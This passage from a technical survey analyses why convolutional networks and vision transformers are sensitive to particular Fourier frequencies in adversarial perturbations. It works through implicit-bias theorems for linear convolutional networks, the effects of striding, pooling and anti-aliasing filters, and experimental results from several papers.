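where $F$ is now the transform of the full gradient, with the sum also running over the colour channels. Only the total matters. If half the power is above the cutoff and anti-aliasing removes all of it, the attacker's maximum effect falls by just 29%. Reducing the gradient by 29% at every frequency would have the same effect, although the aliasing account predicts only the first of these changes.

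An attacker can also switch to frequencies below the cutoff. *A Fourier Perspective* argues that this should be easy because standard networks are robust only at the very lowest frequencies. But Krishnamachari and colleagues cite work by Sharma and others in which attacks restricted to low frequencies could not easily fool standard ImageNet networks. The improvement in PGD accuracy therefore depends on both what the filter did above the cutoff and how vulnerable the network remains below it. FLC's small gain under PGD after clean training could occur with a large drop in sensitivity to fine waves or with hardly any.

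## The frequency preference that gradient descent creates without downsampling

Training alone can make a network especially sensitive to a few waves, even if no layer discards any samples. The clearest proof is for linear convolutional networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) works out which solution gradient descent converges to when many solutions fit the training data perfectly. This preference for some solutions over others is called implicit bias.

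### The theorem

The network takes a row $x$ of $D$ numbers and outputs one score, whose sign is the predicted class. The first $L-1$ layers are single-channel convolutions with stride 1. Each kernel is as long as the row, which wraps around at its ends. The last layer multiplies every entry by its own weight and adds up the products. Without nonlinearities, the score is $\beta\cdot x$, where the predictor $\beta$ is a row of numbers.

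A stack of fully connected layers also computes $\beta\cdot x$, and both kinds of network can produce any $\beta$. They differ only in how $\beta$ depends on the trainable weights, and this difference changes the result of training.

The theorem requires linearly separable data, which means that at least one $\beta$ gives every training example $x_n$ a score with the same sign as its label $y_n=\pm1$. Usually many do. The loss, $\sum_n e^{-y_n\beta\cdot x_n}$, keeps falling as the scores grow, so the weights grow without limit and only the direction of $\beta$ settles. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that $\beta$ ends up pointing towards a stationary point of the problem

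$$\min_\beta\ \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\,\beta\cdot x_n\ge1\ \text{ for all } n,\qquad \|\hat\beta\|_p=\Big(\sum_k|\hat\beta[k]|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At a stationary point, no small permitted change lowers the penalty to first order. With two layers, the problem is convex, so the stationary point is the global minimum. Deeper networks may stop at a stationary point that is not the global minimum.

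For a fully connected network of any depth, the penalty in the same problem is the Euclidean norm $\|\beta\|_2$, and the solution is the classical support vector machine. The Fourier transform preserves this norm, so the penalty gives the Fourier basis no special role.

The proof assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights converge to a direction that separates the classes. It also assumes that the gradient with respect to $\beta$ converges in direction and that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) studied training with infinitely small steps. For that case, they replaced the assumption about the loss with a condition on the starting weights and dropped the assumption about the weights' direction. They still assume that the gradient converges in direction,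 correcting an earlier version of the paper in which they claimed not to need this.

The penalty treats all frequencies alike. It favours predictors that use few frequencies, but the training data determine whether those are low or high. A stride greater than 1 would tie together the frequencies in each alias group, so the theorem as it stands applies only to stride 1.

### Why two layers give an ℓ1 penalty

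Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients, so with two layers $u$ and $v$ the predictor's coefficient at frequency $k$ has magnitude $|\hat u[k]|\,|\hat v[k]|$. Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent on this loss favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. The squared weights needed for one coefficient satisfy

$$|\hat u[k]|^2+|\hat v[k]|^2\ \ge\ 2\,|\hat u[k]|\,|\hat v[k]|=2\,|\hat\beta[k]|,$$

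with equality when the two layers share the work equally. Adding up over all frequencies gives $2\|\hat\beta\|_1$. With $L$ layers, each coefficient costs $L|\hat\beta[k]|^{2/L}$ instead.

Splitting one coefficient of 1 into two of ½ shows the effect of depth. The sum of squares falls from 1 to ½, so an ℓ2 penalty favors spreading the predictor over many frequencies. The ℓ1 penalty stays at 1, so spreading doesn't lower it, and the predictor uses only the frequencies that separate the examples with the smallest penalty. With four layers, the penalty is the sum of square roots, which rises to 1.41 and so discourages spreading.

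Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) found the predicted difference in linear networks trained on CIFAR-10 (*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*). With one hidden layer, $\|\hat\beta\|_1$ averaged 1,598 for full-width kernels and 2,232 for fully connected layers, although $\|\hat\beta\|_2$ was almost the same. With three hidden layers, the averages were 1,418 and 2,168.

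### Robust at every frequency, sensitive to one wave

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses the theorem to show how robust the two-layer network is to Fourier perturbations. Suppose an attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ whose Fourier coefficients are all at most $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. The score then changes by at most $\varepsilon\|\hat\beta\|_1$, and the attacker reaches this limit by matching the perturbation's phase to the predictor's at every frequency. A training example with a score of at least 1 therefore keeps its label as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $1/\|\hat\beta\|_1$. The two-layer network minimizes $\|\hat\beta\|_1$, so no other linear classifier of this form can withstand a larger $\varepsilon$ on all the training examples.

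This is compatible with the claim that the same network is especially sensitive to single waves, because the two statements concern different perturbations. For example, two predictors on a row of four numbers might have Fourier coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) and separate the training examples by the same margin. The first predictor halves the sum of the four numbers, while the second returns only the first number.

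| Perturbation | Its ℓ2 length | Score change for (1, 0, 0, 0) | Score change for (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ at the first frequency | δ | δ | δ/2 |
| δ at all four frequencies | 2δ | δ | 2δ |

The sparse predictor is twice as sensitive as the spread-out predictor to the single wave and half as sensitive to the perturbation spread over all frequencies. It is therefore safer against an attacker with a budget for each frequency, who would use all four, but less safe against an attacker who may use only one wave.

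Under an ordinary ℓ2 budget, the two are equally vulnerable because both have length 1. In general, the fully connected network is at least as robust as the convolutional one to ℓ2 attacks on the training examples, since it minimizes $\|\beta\|_2$ directly. Training a convolutional network can therefore reduce ℓ2 robustness somewhat, even without aliasing.

The sparse predictor is also less sensitive to changes in single pixels. Adding $a$ to the first number changes its score by $a/2$ and the other predictor's score by $a$. A preference for few frequencies could therefore produce the contrast that Tsuzuku and Sato found between single waves and single pixels, even without strided downsampling.

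"Maximally robust" means as robust as a linear classifier can be, which may still not be very robust. The guarantee also covers only training examples and the solution that training eventually reaches. On synthetic data, Faghri and colleagues found that a two-layer convolutional network approached the predicted robustness slowly. They also attacked deep CIFAR-10 networks with a limit on the change to each Fourier coefficient. At a limit of 20/255, accuracy fell almost to zero even for leading adversarially trained networks. Against a standard network, a high-frequency attack worked at 8/255, while a low-frequency attack needed 50/255. The theorem treats all frequencies alike, so it cannot explain this difference.

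### Small kernels and fine perturbations

Real networks use kernels that are only a few pixels wide. Ortega Caro and colleagues proposed that training such kernels by gradient descent produces a preference for high frequencies, which then appears in adversarial perturbations. They compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks with full-width kernels, convolutional networks with small kernels, and locally connected networks. A locally connected layer covers the same small windows as a convolutional layer with small kernels but has separate weights at every position. Each network had one or three hidden layers, with or without ReLU.

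PGD perturbations for the networks with small kernels had the most high-frequency energy, especially with three hidden layers. Those for the locally connected networks had less, so the full effect requires both a small window and the same weights at every position. In another test, on grayscale CIFAR-10 images, the share of the predictor's energy at high frequencies fell steadily as the kernels grew from 3×3 to 32×32.

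The published version of the study, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extends the comparison to five datasets. The frequency below which half of the energy lies was higher for small kernels than for full-width kernels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Caro and colleagues attribute the different results on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, to a lack of useful fine detail. The preference therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

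These small networks probably did no downsampling. The study lists their depth, nonlinearity and number of channels but no stride or pooling, and it models the linear ones with square matrices, which keep each layer's output the same size as its input. If the networks did not downsample, small kernels can shift attacks toward higher frequencies without any aliasing from strides.

The study also followed a ResNet-18, which does downsample, through its training. The perturbations had mostly low frequencies at first, then became finer and smaller as the network learned. The network's strides never changed, so the shift must come from the trained weights, although those weights also control how much the network aliases.

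### Planted cues

Ortega Caro and colleagues next tested which features the networks learn most easily. For each CIFAR-10 class, they generated a fixed random pattern within one frequency band and added it to all of that class's training and test images. A network that learns these patterns can classify the images from the patterns alone. The table shows the test accuracy of linear networks.

| Network | Hidden layers | No cue | Low frequency | Medium frequency | High frequency |
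|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width kernels | 1 | 39.8% | 100.0% | 41.03% | 41.38% |
| Full-width kernels | 3 | 40.1% | 100.0% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Small kernels | 1 | 41.8% | 100.0% | 49.99% | 53.60% |
| Small kernels | 3 | 42.5% | 100.0% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7% | 100.0% | 44.39% | 46.23% |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2% | 100.0% | 47.36% | 54.73% |

The deep network with small kernels learned the high-frequency cue almost perfectly, while the deep full-width network barely used it. All these networks can compute the same linear functions, so the 57-point gap comes from training.

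The result is weaker evidence for a preference specifically for high frequencies, because the deep small-kernel network learned the medium-frequency cue almost as well as the high-frequency one. The strength of the cue also differed by a factor of 1,000 between the low and high bands, so the table shows how networks compare within a band but not which band a given network prefers.

In another experiment, they scattered the cue over a random tenth of all frequencies. Linear networks with small kernels reached 92.3%, compared with 79.6% for full-width kernels and 45.3% for fully connected layers. Small kernels may therefore just make planted cues easier to learn at any frequency. Training settings could also contribute to the gap. The study lists a learning rate of 0.002 for full-width networks, a fifth of the rate for some small-kernel networks, and Faghri and colleagues found that full-width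 networks converge slowly.

### Does a small kernel force energy upward?

Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the preference with the Fourier uncertainty principle, which implies that a signal confined to a few positions must spread over a wide band of frequencies. They conclude that shrinking a kernel moves its energy towards high frequencies.

The principle rules out a strict frequency limit for a small kernel, but it does not favour low or high frequencies. Flipping the sign of every second weight shifts a kernel's spectrum by half the frequency range, which swaps low and high frequencies without changing the kernel's width. Any conclusion that depends only on width must therefore hold equally for both ends of the spectrum. On a long row, the average [1, 1]/2 has 82% of its energy in the lower half of the spectrum, and the difference [1, −1]/2 has 82% in the upper half. Shrinking either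 one to a single weight gives a flat spectrum, with 50% in each half. Narrowing a kernel thus tends to flatten its spectrum, which raises the high-frequency share only if the wider kernel favoured low frequencies.

Their proof has a further problem in extending from one kernel to a stack, where it bounds the stack's low-frequency share by the product of the layers' shares. For two successive two-point averages, the bound would be 67%, but the combined filter [1, 2, 1]/4 has 92% of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range. The proof also omits the last layer, which has a weight for every position and can have any spectrum. The principle alone also cannot explain the result for locally connected layers, whose windows are just as small.

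Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, give exact results for two-layer linear networks with small kernels. For a kernel with one weight, the penalty is $2\sqrt D\,\|\beta\|_2$, which has no frequency preference. For two weights it is

$$2\sqrt D\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\frac{|\hat\beta[k]|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi k/D)}}.$$

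The sum penalizes low frequencies less when α is positive and high frequencies less when α is negative. The formula uses whichever α gives the smaller sum, so a predictor and its mirror image at the other end of the spectrum get the same penalty.

Yun and colleagues prove that the weights of such a network converge to singular vectors of a matrix built from the training examples. For a two-weight kernel, the only two possible shapes are normally the average [1, 1] and the difference [1, −1]. With a single training example, the kernel becomes the average if neighbouring values are positively correlated and the difference if they are negatively correlated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so training on one photograph would produce the average, which is a low-pass kernel. With many photographs, the matrix depends on a weighted sum of the examples, with opposite signs for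 the two classes. Coarse structure common to both classes can cancel in that sum and leave fine detail. This might be why small kernels learned high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

Small kernels also weaken the preference for few frequencies. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that with $K$ weights the penalty lies between $2\sqrt{D/K}\,\|\beta\|_2$ and $2\sqrt D\,\|\beta\|_2$, so for small $K$ it stays close to the fully connected penalty. Measurements by Ortega Caro and colleagues are consistent with this. In their linear networks with one hidden layer, $\|\hat\beta\|_1$ was 2,623 for small kernels and 2,232 for fully connected layers. With ReLU, PGD perturbations were also more spread out over the spectrum for small-kernel networks than for fully connected ones. The sparsity theorem therefore poorly explains why single waves harm ordinary networks, whose kernels are small.

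Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for images with one input channel, the penalty is the same for any number of output channels, so adding output channels does not restore the sparsity. Their experiments on MNIST suggest that this also holds with ReLU.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers offer another way to separate convolution from downsampling. Their first step, the patch embedding, uses the same weights to turn each square patch of the image into a list of numbers, so it is a convolution whose stride equals its kernel width. With 8×8 patches, the stride is 8 and each alias group has 64 waves.

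Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 patches on CIFAR-10. PGD perturbations for all three had more low-frequency energy than those for a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy (about 80%). Smaller patches gave finer perturbations. They found the same effect of patch size on ImageNet, where attacks on convolutional networks had the highest frequencies, attacks on transformers had the lowest, and attacks on hybrids fell in between.

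The largest patches produced the coarsest perturbations, the opposite of what would happen if a larger stride by itself made attacks finer. The patch comparison can't isolate the effect of stride, though, because the kernel grows with the stride. An embedding with enough output channels can also keep all the information in a patch, despite the aliasing in each channel.

In a second experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues kept the stride fixed but gave every patch its own embedding weights, which made the perturbations lower in frequency at all three patch sizes. With 4×4 patches, accuracy was nearly unchanged (80.1% with shared weights and 80.2% without), so a weaker classifier probably doesn't explain the shift at that size. At least in these transformers, sharing weights across positions affected the frequency of the perturbations without any change in the stride.

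Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, removed all but the lowest frequencies, and gradually put the rest back. At first, convolutional networks classified the attacked images about as well as clean images filtered the same way. Their accuracy on attacked images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero as the higher frequencies returned. Three transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies. This difference between architectures also appeared on two other datasets and under four attacks.

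### Coarser attacks still succeed

The preference changed the frequency of the perturbations that PGD found, but it gave the networks almost no protection at a budget of 8/255. In the experiments by Ortega Caro and colleagues, PGD at this budget fooled every small network on all test images, whatever its kernel size, and fooled the transformers at least 99.7% of the time.

Frequencies that an unrestricted attack doesn't use can also be harmful. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used PGD restricted to one part of the spectrum to attack models that answer questions about images. At 8/255, low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79% of 400 samples and high-frequency attacks on 82%.

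Some vulnerability exists before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights typically have adversarial perturbations of ℓ2 length on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. This is essentially the smallest possible order, and a single gradient step is enough to find one. For a CIFAR-10 image, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 1.8%.

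## Separating the effect of downsampling from the effect of training

Ortega Caro and colleagues found that training can create a frequency preference in networks that probably did no downsampling. However, when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers from convolutional networks, a strong frequency preference mostly disappeared.

### Classes that differ by one wave

They built many artificial datasets of 32×32 grayscale images, each with two classes, $y=\pm1$. An image in one of these datasets is

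$$x=\epsilon\,y\,v+w,$$

where $v$ is a single wave of length 1 and $w$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction except $v$. Each dataset uses a different wave. In the main experiment ε was 1 and σ was 3, so the noise along any other wave was three times as strong as the signal. There is no noise along $v$ itself, so a linear classifier that measures only the amount of $v$ in an image makes no mistakes.

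Given 10,000 training images, logistic regression (a single linear layer) found this rule for every wave, but the convolutional networks (LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) each did well at some frequencies and badly at others. These frequencies differed between architectures. All the networks except LeNet classified nearly every training image correctly, so they had fitted the noise at the frequencies where they did badly.

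These networks could represent the right rule, since without noise all except LeNet generalized at every frequency. In a related test, ResNet-18 reached perfect accuracy in every direction tried once it had enough training images. Its failures with less data therefore reflect a bias toward some of the many solutions that fit the training images.

When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers and resized the fully connected layers to match, accuracy improved and became about equal across frequencies. They conclude that pooling is a major source of the preference for certain frequencies. They add that excess capacity can't explain the original failures, because removing pooling increases capacity.

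### What else changes when pooling goes

Removing a pooling layer stops the network from discarding samples, but it also removes the average or maximum computed just before that step. Later kernels then cover a smaller part of the image, and the final layer gets separate weights for many more positions.

The final averaging layer of a standard ResNet or DenseNet is also a pooling layer. In a linear network with stride 1, it blocks every wave except uniform grey, so removing it could by itself equalize the frequencies. Removing only the pooling layers would also leave in place the strided convolutions, which do most of the downsampling in a ResNet. The experiment is good evidence that pooling affects what a network learns, but it doesn't show that folding is the reason.

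A network's vulnerability also depends on what it learned in training, while the experiment measures only what it can learn easily. Logistic regression learns every wave equally well, but after training on one of these datasets it is sensitive mainly to the wave that separates the classes. Similarly, a network that can learn from fine waves may not use them if its training images have no useful fine detail.

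Two experiments on CIFAR-10 show that an architecture's preference for certain directions in image space affects which features it learns from photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first ranked the directions an architecture favours, which they call its neural anisotropy directions. They then added a weak artificial cue to the label along some of these directions in the training images. A ResNet-18 relied on the cue and did very badly on ordinary test images when the cue lay along the most favoured directions, but it learned the real features almost as well as usual when the cue lay along the least favoured ones. In the other experiment, they reversed the order of the directions in all the images, which loses no information, and test accuracy fell significantly. They did not attack any of these networks.

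### Information lost in folding

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe two ways in which pooling could favour some frequencies. One is that folding mixes the signal with noise. Suppose a pooling layer with stride $S$ and prefilter $m$ acts directly on a row of $D$ numbers, and let $M=D/S$. The signal wave ℓ then shares an output frequency with the noise on the other $S-1$ waves in its alias group. Their Theorem 1 gives the best accuracy that any later classifier can reach:

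$$1-Q\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\gamma_\ell}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),\qquad \gamma_\ell=|\hat m[\ell]|\,\sqrt{\frac{S}{E_\ell}},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $a$, and $E_\ell$ is the sum of the filter's squared responses to the other $S-1$ waves in the group.

Without a prefilter, every response is 1, so $E_\ell=S-1$ and $\gamma_\ell^2=S/(S-1)$ for every wave. Plain striding therefore loses the same amount of information at every frequency. With an ideal low-pass filter, $E_\ell$ is zero for waves below the new Nyquist limit, so the layer keeps them free of noise. For waves above the limit, $\hat m[\ell]$ is zero, so the layer removes them.

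The factor $S$ in $\gamma_\ell^2$ is a mistake. Folding divides both the signal and the noise by $\sqrt S$, but the proof divides only the noise. The flat filter should therefore give $1/(S-1)$, which is still the same at every frequency. At stride 2, the printed formula still gives the right accuracies because a misplaced constant elsewhere cancels the error. The table applies the formula to the eight-sample example, with ε = 1 and σ = 3.

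| Signal wave | No prefilter | [1, 1]/2 | [1, 2, 1]/4 | Ideal low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One cycle | 63% | 79% | 97% | 100% |
| Three cycles | 63% | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| Alternating | 63% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

So the prefilter creates the preference, and a better anti-aliasing filter makes it stronger. The last column corresponds to FLC pooling, which has an ideal cutoff.

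These limits apply to one channel with no layers before the pooling. A trained convolution before the pooling layer can filter out the noise before it folds, and the signal then survives at any frequency that the convolution does not remove completely. ResNet-18 reached perfect accuracy with more training images, which also suggests that lost information was not its main problem, since more data cannot restore information that the architecture discards.

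### Slower learning behind a blur

The other way is through the speed of gradient descent. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analyse a simplified linear network that acts on the Fourier coefficients of its input,

$$f(x)=\theta^{\top}A\,(m\odot\phi\odot x).$$

Here φ is the trainable response of a stack of convolutions at each frequency, $m$ is the fixed prefilter, $A$ folds the spectrum, θ contains the output weights, and ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. The loss is the squared error, and the noise now covers every wave, including the signal.

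Lemma 1 gives the average curvature of the loss with respect to φ when the weights are random. Up to a constant factor, the curvature at frequency $k$ is $m^2[k]\,\sigma^2$, with an extra $m^2[\ell]\,\epsilon^2$ at the signal frequency. Gradient descent must take steps short enough for the most strongly curved direction, or it will oscillate, and such steps make slow progress where the curvature is low. Convergence therefore depends on the ratio

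$$\zeta(\ell)=\frac{\epsilon^2\,m^2[\ell]}{\sigma^2\,\max_k m^2[k]}.$$

For the filter [1, 1]/2, this ratio for the three-cycle wave is 15% of its value for the constant, so learning the three-cycle wave should take about seven times as many steps. Real networks also learned some frequencies more slowly. Even with much less noise (σ = 0.5), the number of training steps needed to reach a small loss depended strongly on the wave.

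With a flat prefilter, ζ is the same at all frequencies, and the folding matrix $A$ changes the curvature only by a constant factor. A blur with no stride after it would therefore produce the same ranking of frequencies, so Lemma 1 is a result about blurring and gradient descent that would hold without aliasing. One way to test this is to use an optimizer that takes longer steps where the curvature is low. This should weaken the preference, whereas no optimizer can recover information that the architecture has removed.

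### Mixtures favoured before training

Plain striding treats single waves equally but can still favour some mixtures of them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate an architecture's preferred directions by finding where the output's gradient tends to be largest in networks with random weights. For ResNet-18, the spectra of these directions look like combs of spikes.

A strided layer with random weights can produce such combs. When a three-weight kernel moves two positions at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once. If all the weights are independent, the average squared gradient is twice as large at the pixels covered twice. A pattern confined to those pixels is an equal mixture of waves and their aliases. On an image, a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 covers a quarter of the pixels four times, and a pattern confined to those pixels combines all four waves of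 an alias group equally. Kernels whose width is a multiple of the stride cover every pixel equally, so they do not create this imbalance.

If the spikes for ResNet-18 are spaced like its alias groups, uneven coverage would explain them well. Uneven coverage would also be an effect of striding that exists before training. Comparing the spacing for 3×3 and 4×4 strided kernels would be an easy test.

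### A penalty on alias groups

Striding also changes which solution gradient descent favours. Gunasekar and colleagues derived the ℓ1 penalty on Fourier coefficients for stride 1, but they also proved a more general theorem. It covers any network whose linear predictor β is a homogeneous polynomial in the weights, meaning that doubling all the weights multiplies β by a fixed power of two. Under the theorem's convergence assumptions, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a constrained problem, which is to minimize the sum of squared weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1 for its own class.

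A strided linear network satisfies this condition. The next step is to find the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given β. A limited literature search found no published version of this calculation for strided networks, so here are the steps.

Take a two-layer network with one channel. The first layer has a kernel $u$ as long as the input row and a stride of $S$, and the second layer has one weight for each of the $M$ outputs, collected in $v$. With the same scaling of convolution that Gunasekar and colleagues use, the folding formula gives

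$$|\hat\beta[kM+t]|=\frac{1}{\sqrt S}\,|\hat u[kM+t]|\,|\hat v[t]|.$$

All $S$ waves in an alias group share the coefficient $\hat v[t]$. The squared weights that the group needs are therefore

$$\sum_k|\hat u[kM+t]|^2+|\hat v[t]|^2=\frac{S\sum_k|\hat\beta[kM+t]|^2}{|\hat v[t]|^2}+|\hat v[t]|^2\ \ge\ 2\sqrt S\,\Big(\sum_k|\hat\beta[kM+t]|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

with equality for the best choice of $|\hat v[t]|$. Adding up over the groups gives the penalty

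$$R(\beta)=2\sqrt S\,\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{S-1}|\hat\beta[kM+t]|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The penalty is an ℓ2 norm within each alias group and an ordinary sum across groups. Suppose β has a coefficient of 3 on the constant wave and 4 on the alternating pattern. With stride 1 they belong to different groups and cost 3 + 4 = 7. With stride 2 they share a group and cost $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. (The factor $2\sqrt S$ is the same for every β, so it does not affect which one has the lowest penalty.)

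With stride 1, the formula reduces to the ℓ1 penalty of an ordinary convolutional network. When the stride equals the row length, there is only one group, and the penalty is proportional to $\|\beta\|_2$, as in a fully connected network. Increasing the stride moves the implicit bias from the convolutional case to the fully connected one.

The minimum-penalty predictor tends to use few alias groups, but the penalty doesn't favor using only one wave within a group. In each group the predictor uses, the waves have the same relative strengths as in a weighted sum of the training examples, with opposite signs for the two classes. An attack that uses only one wave can therefore be weaker than one that uses a mixture. In the example with coefficients 3 and 4, the best single wave changes the score 4/5 as much as the best mixture of the same ℓ2 length. Tsuzuku and Sato's analysis of a strided layer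 also led to mixtures within alias groups, but it considered fixed weights, whereas here training determines the mixture.

A theorem published by Jagadeesan and colleagues supports this result. They studied two-layer linear networks with multi-channel inputs and found that, for full-width kernels, the penalty is the sum over frequencies of the ℓ2 norm across input channels. A layer with stride $S$ on one row is equivalent to a layer with stride 1 whose $S$ input channels are shorter rows, one for each starting position. At each frequency, the Fourier coefficients of those shorter rows are a rotation of the coefficients in one alias group, so the ℓ2 norms are equal and the two penalties agree.

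### Adding a prefilter to the penalty

If a fixed prefilter $m$ sits between the convolution and the stride, the first layer needs larger weights at frequencies that the filter weakens. The same calculation then gives

$$R(\beta)=2\sqrt S\,\sum_t\Big(\sum_k\frac{|\hat\beta[kM+t]|^2}{|\hat m[kM+t]|^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The stride determines which waves share a group, and the filter determines how large the weights must be to use each wave. With the filter [1, 1]/2 on eight samples, a coefficient of 1 on the three-cycle wave requires weights 2.4 times as large as on the one-cycle wave. The filter removes the alternating pattern, so no weights can use it. The same filter with stride 1 would give the same ratios for single waves. In this model, striding by itself therefore favours neither low nor high frequencies.

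### Limits of the minimum-norm argument

The theorem guarantees only a stationary point in the space of weights. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that such a point need not be stationary in terms of the predictor β. For example, if both layers have zero weight on an entire alias group, the gradient there is also zero, so the weights stay at zero even if using that group would lower the penalty. They resolved this for stride 1 with a separate proof. The strided calculation has no such proof, so it gives the exact penalty but doesn't establish that gradient descent minimizes it.

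The calculation also assumes one channel, one output, rows that wrap around, full-width kernels and no nonlinearities. Small kernels change the implicit bias even at stride 1. Real networks stop training after a finite time, while the theorem describes the direction the weights approach in the limit.

### Strides with small kernels

With small kernels, a stride restricts which predictors a network can represent. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Kohn, Merkh and colleagues, 2021) studies linear networks with one filter per layer and treats each filter as a polynomial. Stacking layers with stride 1 multiplies the polynomials. Two kernels $[a,b]$ and $[c,d]$ combine into $[ac,\ ad+bc,\ bd]$, which can equal $[A,B,C]$ only if $B^2\ge4AC$, so these two layers can produce $[1,2,1]$ but not $[1,0,1]$.

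If the first layer has stride 2, Kohn and colleagues' composition formula gives the four-weight filter $[ac,\ bc,\ ad,\ bd]$. The product of its outer weights must equal the product of its inner weights, so the network has only three degrees of freedom for four weights. They note that larger strides typically restrict the network in this way. *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2023) adds that the last layer's stride does not affect the set of filters, since no layer follows it.

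After the first stride, a wave and its alias are the same wave, so all later layers multiply them by the same factor. In a linear network with one channel, only the first kernel can therefore change their relative strength. A network with several channels can combine the outputs of first-layer kernels that weight the two waves differently.

Striding also changes the implicit bias. Kohn and colleagues predict that training with stride 1 will often produce repeated filters, and the minimum-norm argument supports this prediction in the two-kernel example. For two kernels, the smallest sum of squared weights is twice the product of their norms. Divided by the norm of the combined filter, this sum is 1.63 for [1, 2, 1], which repeats [1, 1], and 2.83 for [1, 0, −1], which combines [1, 1] with [1, −1]. The ratio is also 1.63 for the fine-grained filter [1, −2, 1], which repeats [1, −1], so the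 preference is for repetition and not for low frequencies. With stride 2, the product of the kernel norms equals the norm of the combined filter, so the ratio is 2 for every filter the network can produce and the preference for repeated filters disappears.

### Pooling in very deep and very wide networks

In theories that include nonlinearities, too, the filter does more than the discarding of samples to determine which frequencies a network favours. Wen and Jacot (2024), in *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, studied very deep ReLU networks trained with a penalty on squared weights. Every layer except the last applies a fixed pooling filter $m$, without a stride. To pass on a wave of frequency $k$ unchanged, a layer needs a weight of $1/\hat m[k]$ to undo the filter's weakening, so keeping the wave in one channel adds $\hat m[k]^{-2}$ to the penalty per layer. Wen and Jacot conjecture that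 in the limit of great depth, the penalty per layer needed to represent a function is the smallest possible sum of these terms over the frequencies its middle layers keep. They prove that the penalty per layer is never higher than this sum, and equals it in some cases.

In their experiments, such a network discarded fine detail without any downsampling. A 12-layer network trained to copy images of the digit 0 kept three constant components and five low-frequency ones in its middle layers. But another network kept fine detail when the data required it. It learned to copy images made of smooth shapes multiplied by a fine repeating pattern, and its middle layers kept the shapes at low frequencies and the pattern at a single high frequency.

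Wen and Jacot then add a stride in the middle of the network. The stride does no harm if at most one wave in each alias group is in use at that point, because no waves overlap. They argue that this justifies downsampling in networks that have already concentrated their information at low frequencies. Trained image classifiers don't seem to reach that state, since Ribeiro and Schön found two or more significant waves in many alias groups of a ResNet-34. Wen and Jacot also acknowledge that they assume full-width kernels and that nobody has shown gradient descent finds the small-weight solutions they describe.

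At the opposite extreme, a very wide network's weights barely change during training, and the network behaves like a kernel method, which fits a function using fixed similarities between inputs. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2021) uses this approximation to study average pooling and downsampling separately. Its inputs are rows of $d$ random values of ±1. It defines a function's frequency by how the output changes as the input shifts. This matches the frequency of a wave in the input for linear functions, but can differ from it for other functions.

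Averaging over ω neighbouring positions multiplies the weight that the method gives to frequency $j$ by

$$\kappa_j=1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\omega-1}\Big(1-\frac k\omega\Big)\cos\frac{2\pi jk}{d},$$

which is ω times the squared response of the averaging filter. Without averaging, $\kappa_j=1$ at every frequency. For ω = 5 and $d=30$, it is 5 for functions that do not change under shifts and 0.2 for functions that change sign with every shift. In simulations with these values, the method without pooling learned a low-frequency and a high-frequency function equally well, and with pooling it did worse on the high-frequency one. With pooling over the whole row, it could not learn the high-frequency function at all.

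Downsampling after average pooling made little difference at low frequencies. Misiakiewicz and Mei prove that when the stride equals the pooling width, downsampling leaves the shift-invariant functions unaffected. They conjecture, with numerical support, that low frequencies in general stay approximately unchanged if the stride is no larger than the pooling width. Downsampling changes the functions the method treats as basic units, so that each one mixes frequencies from a single alias group, as in the linear networks.

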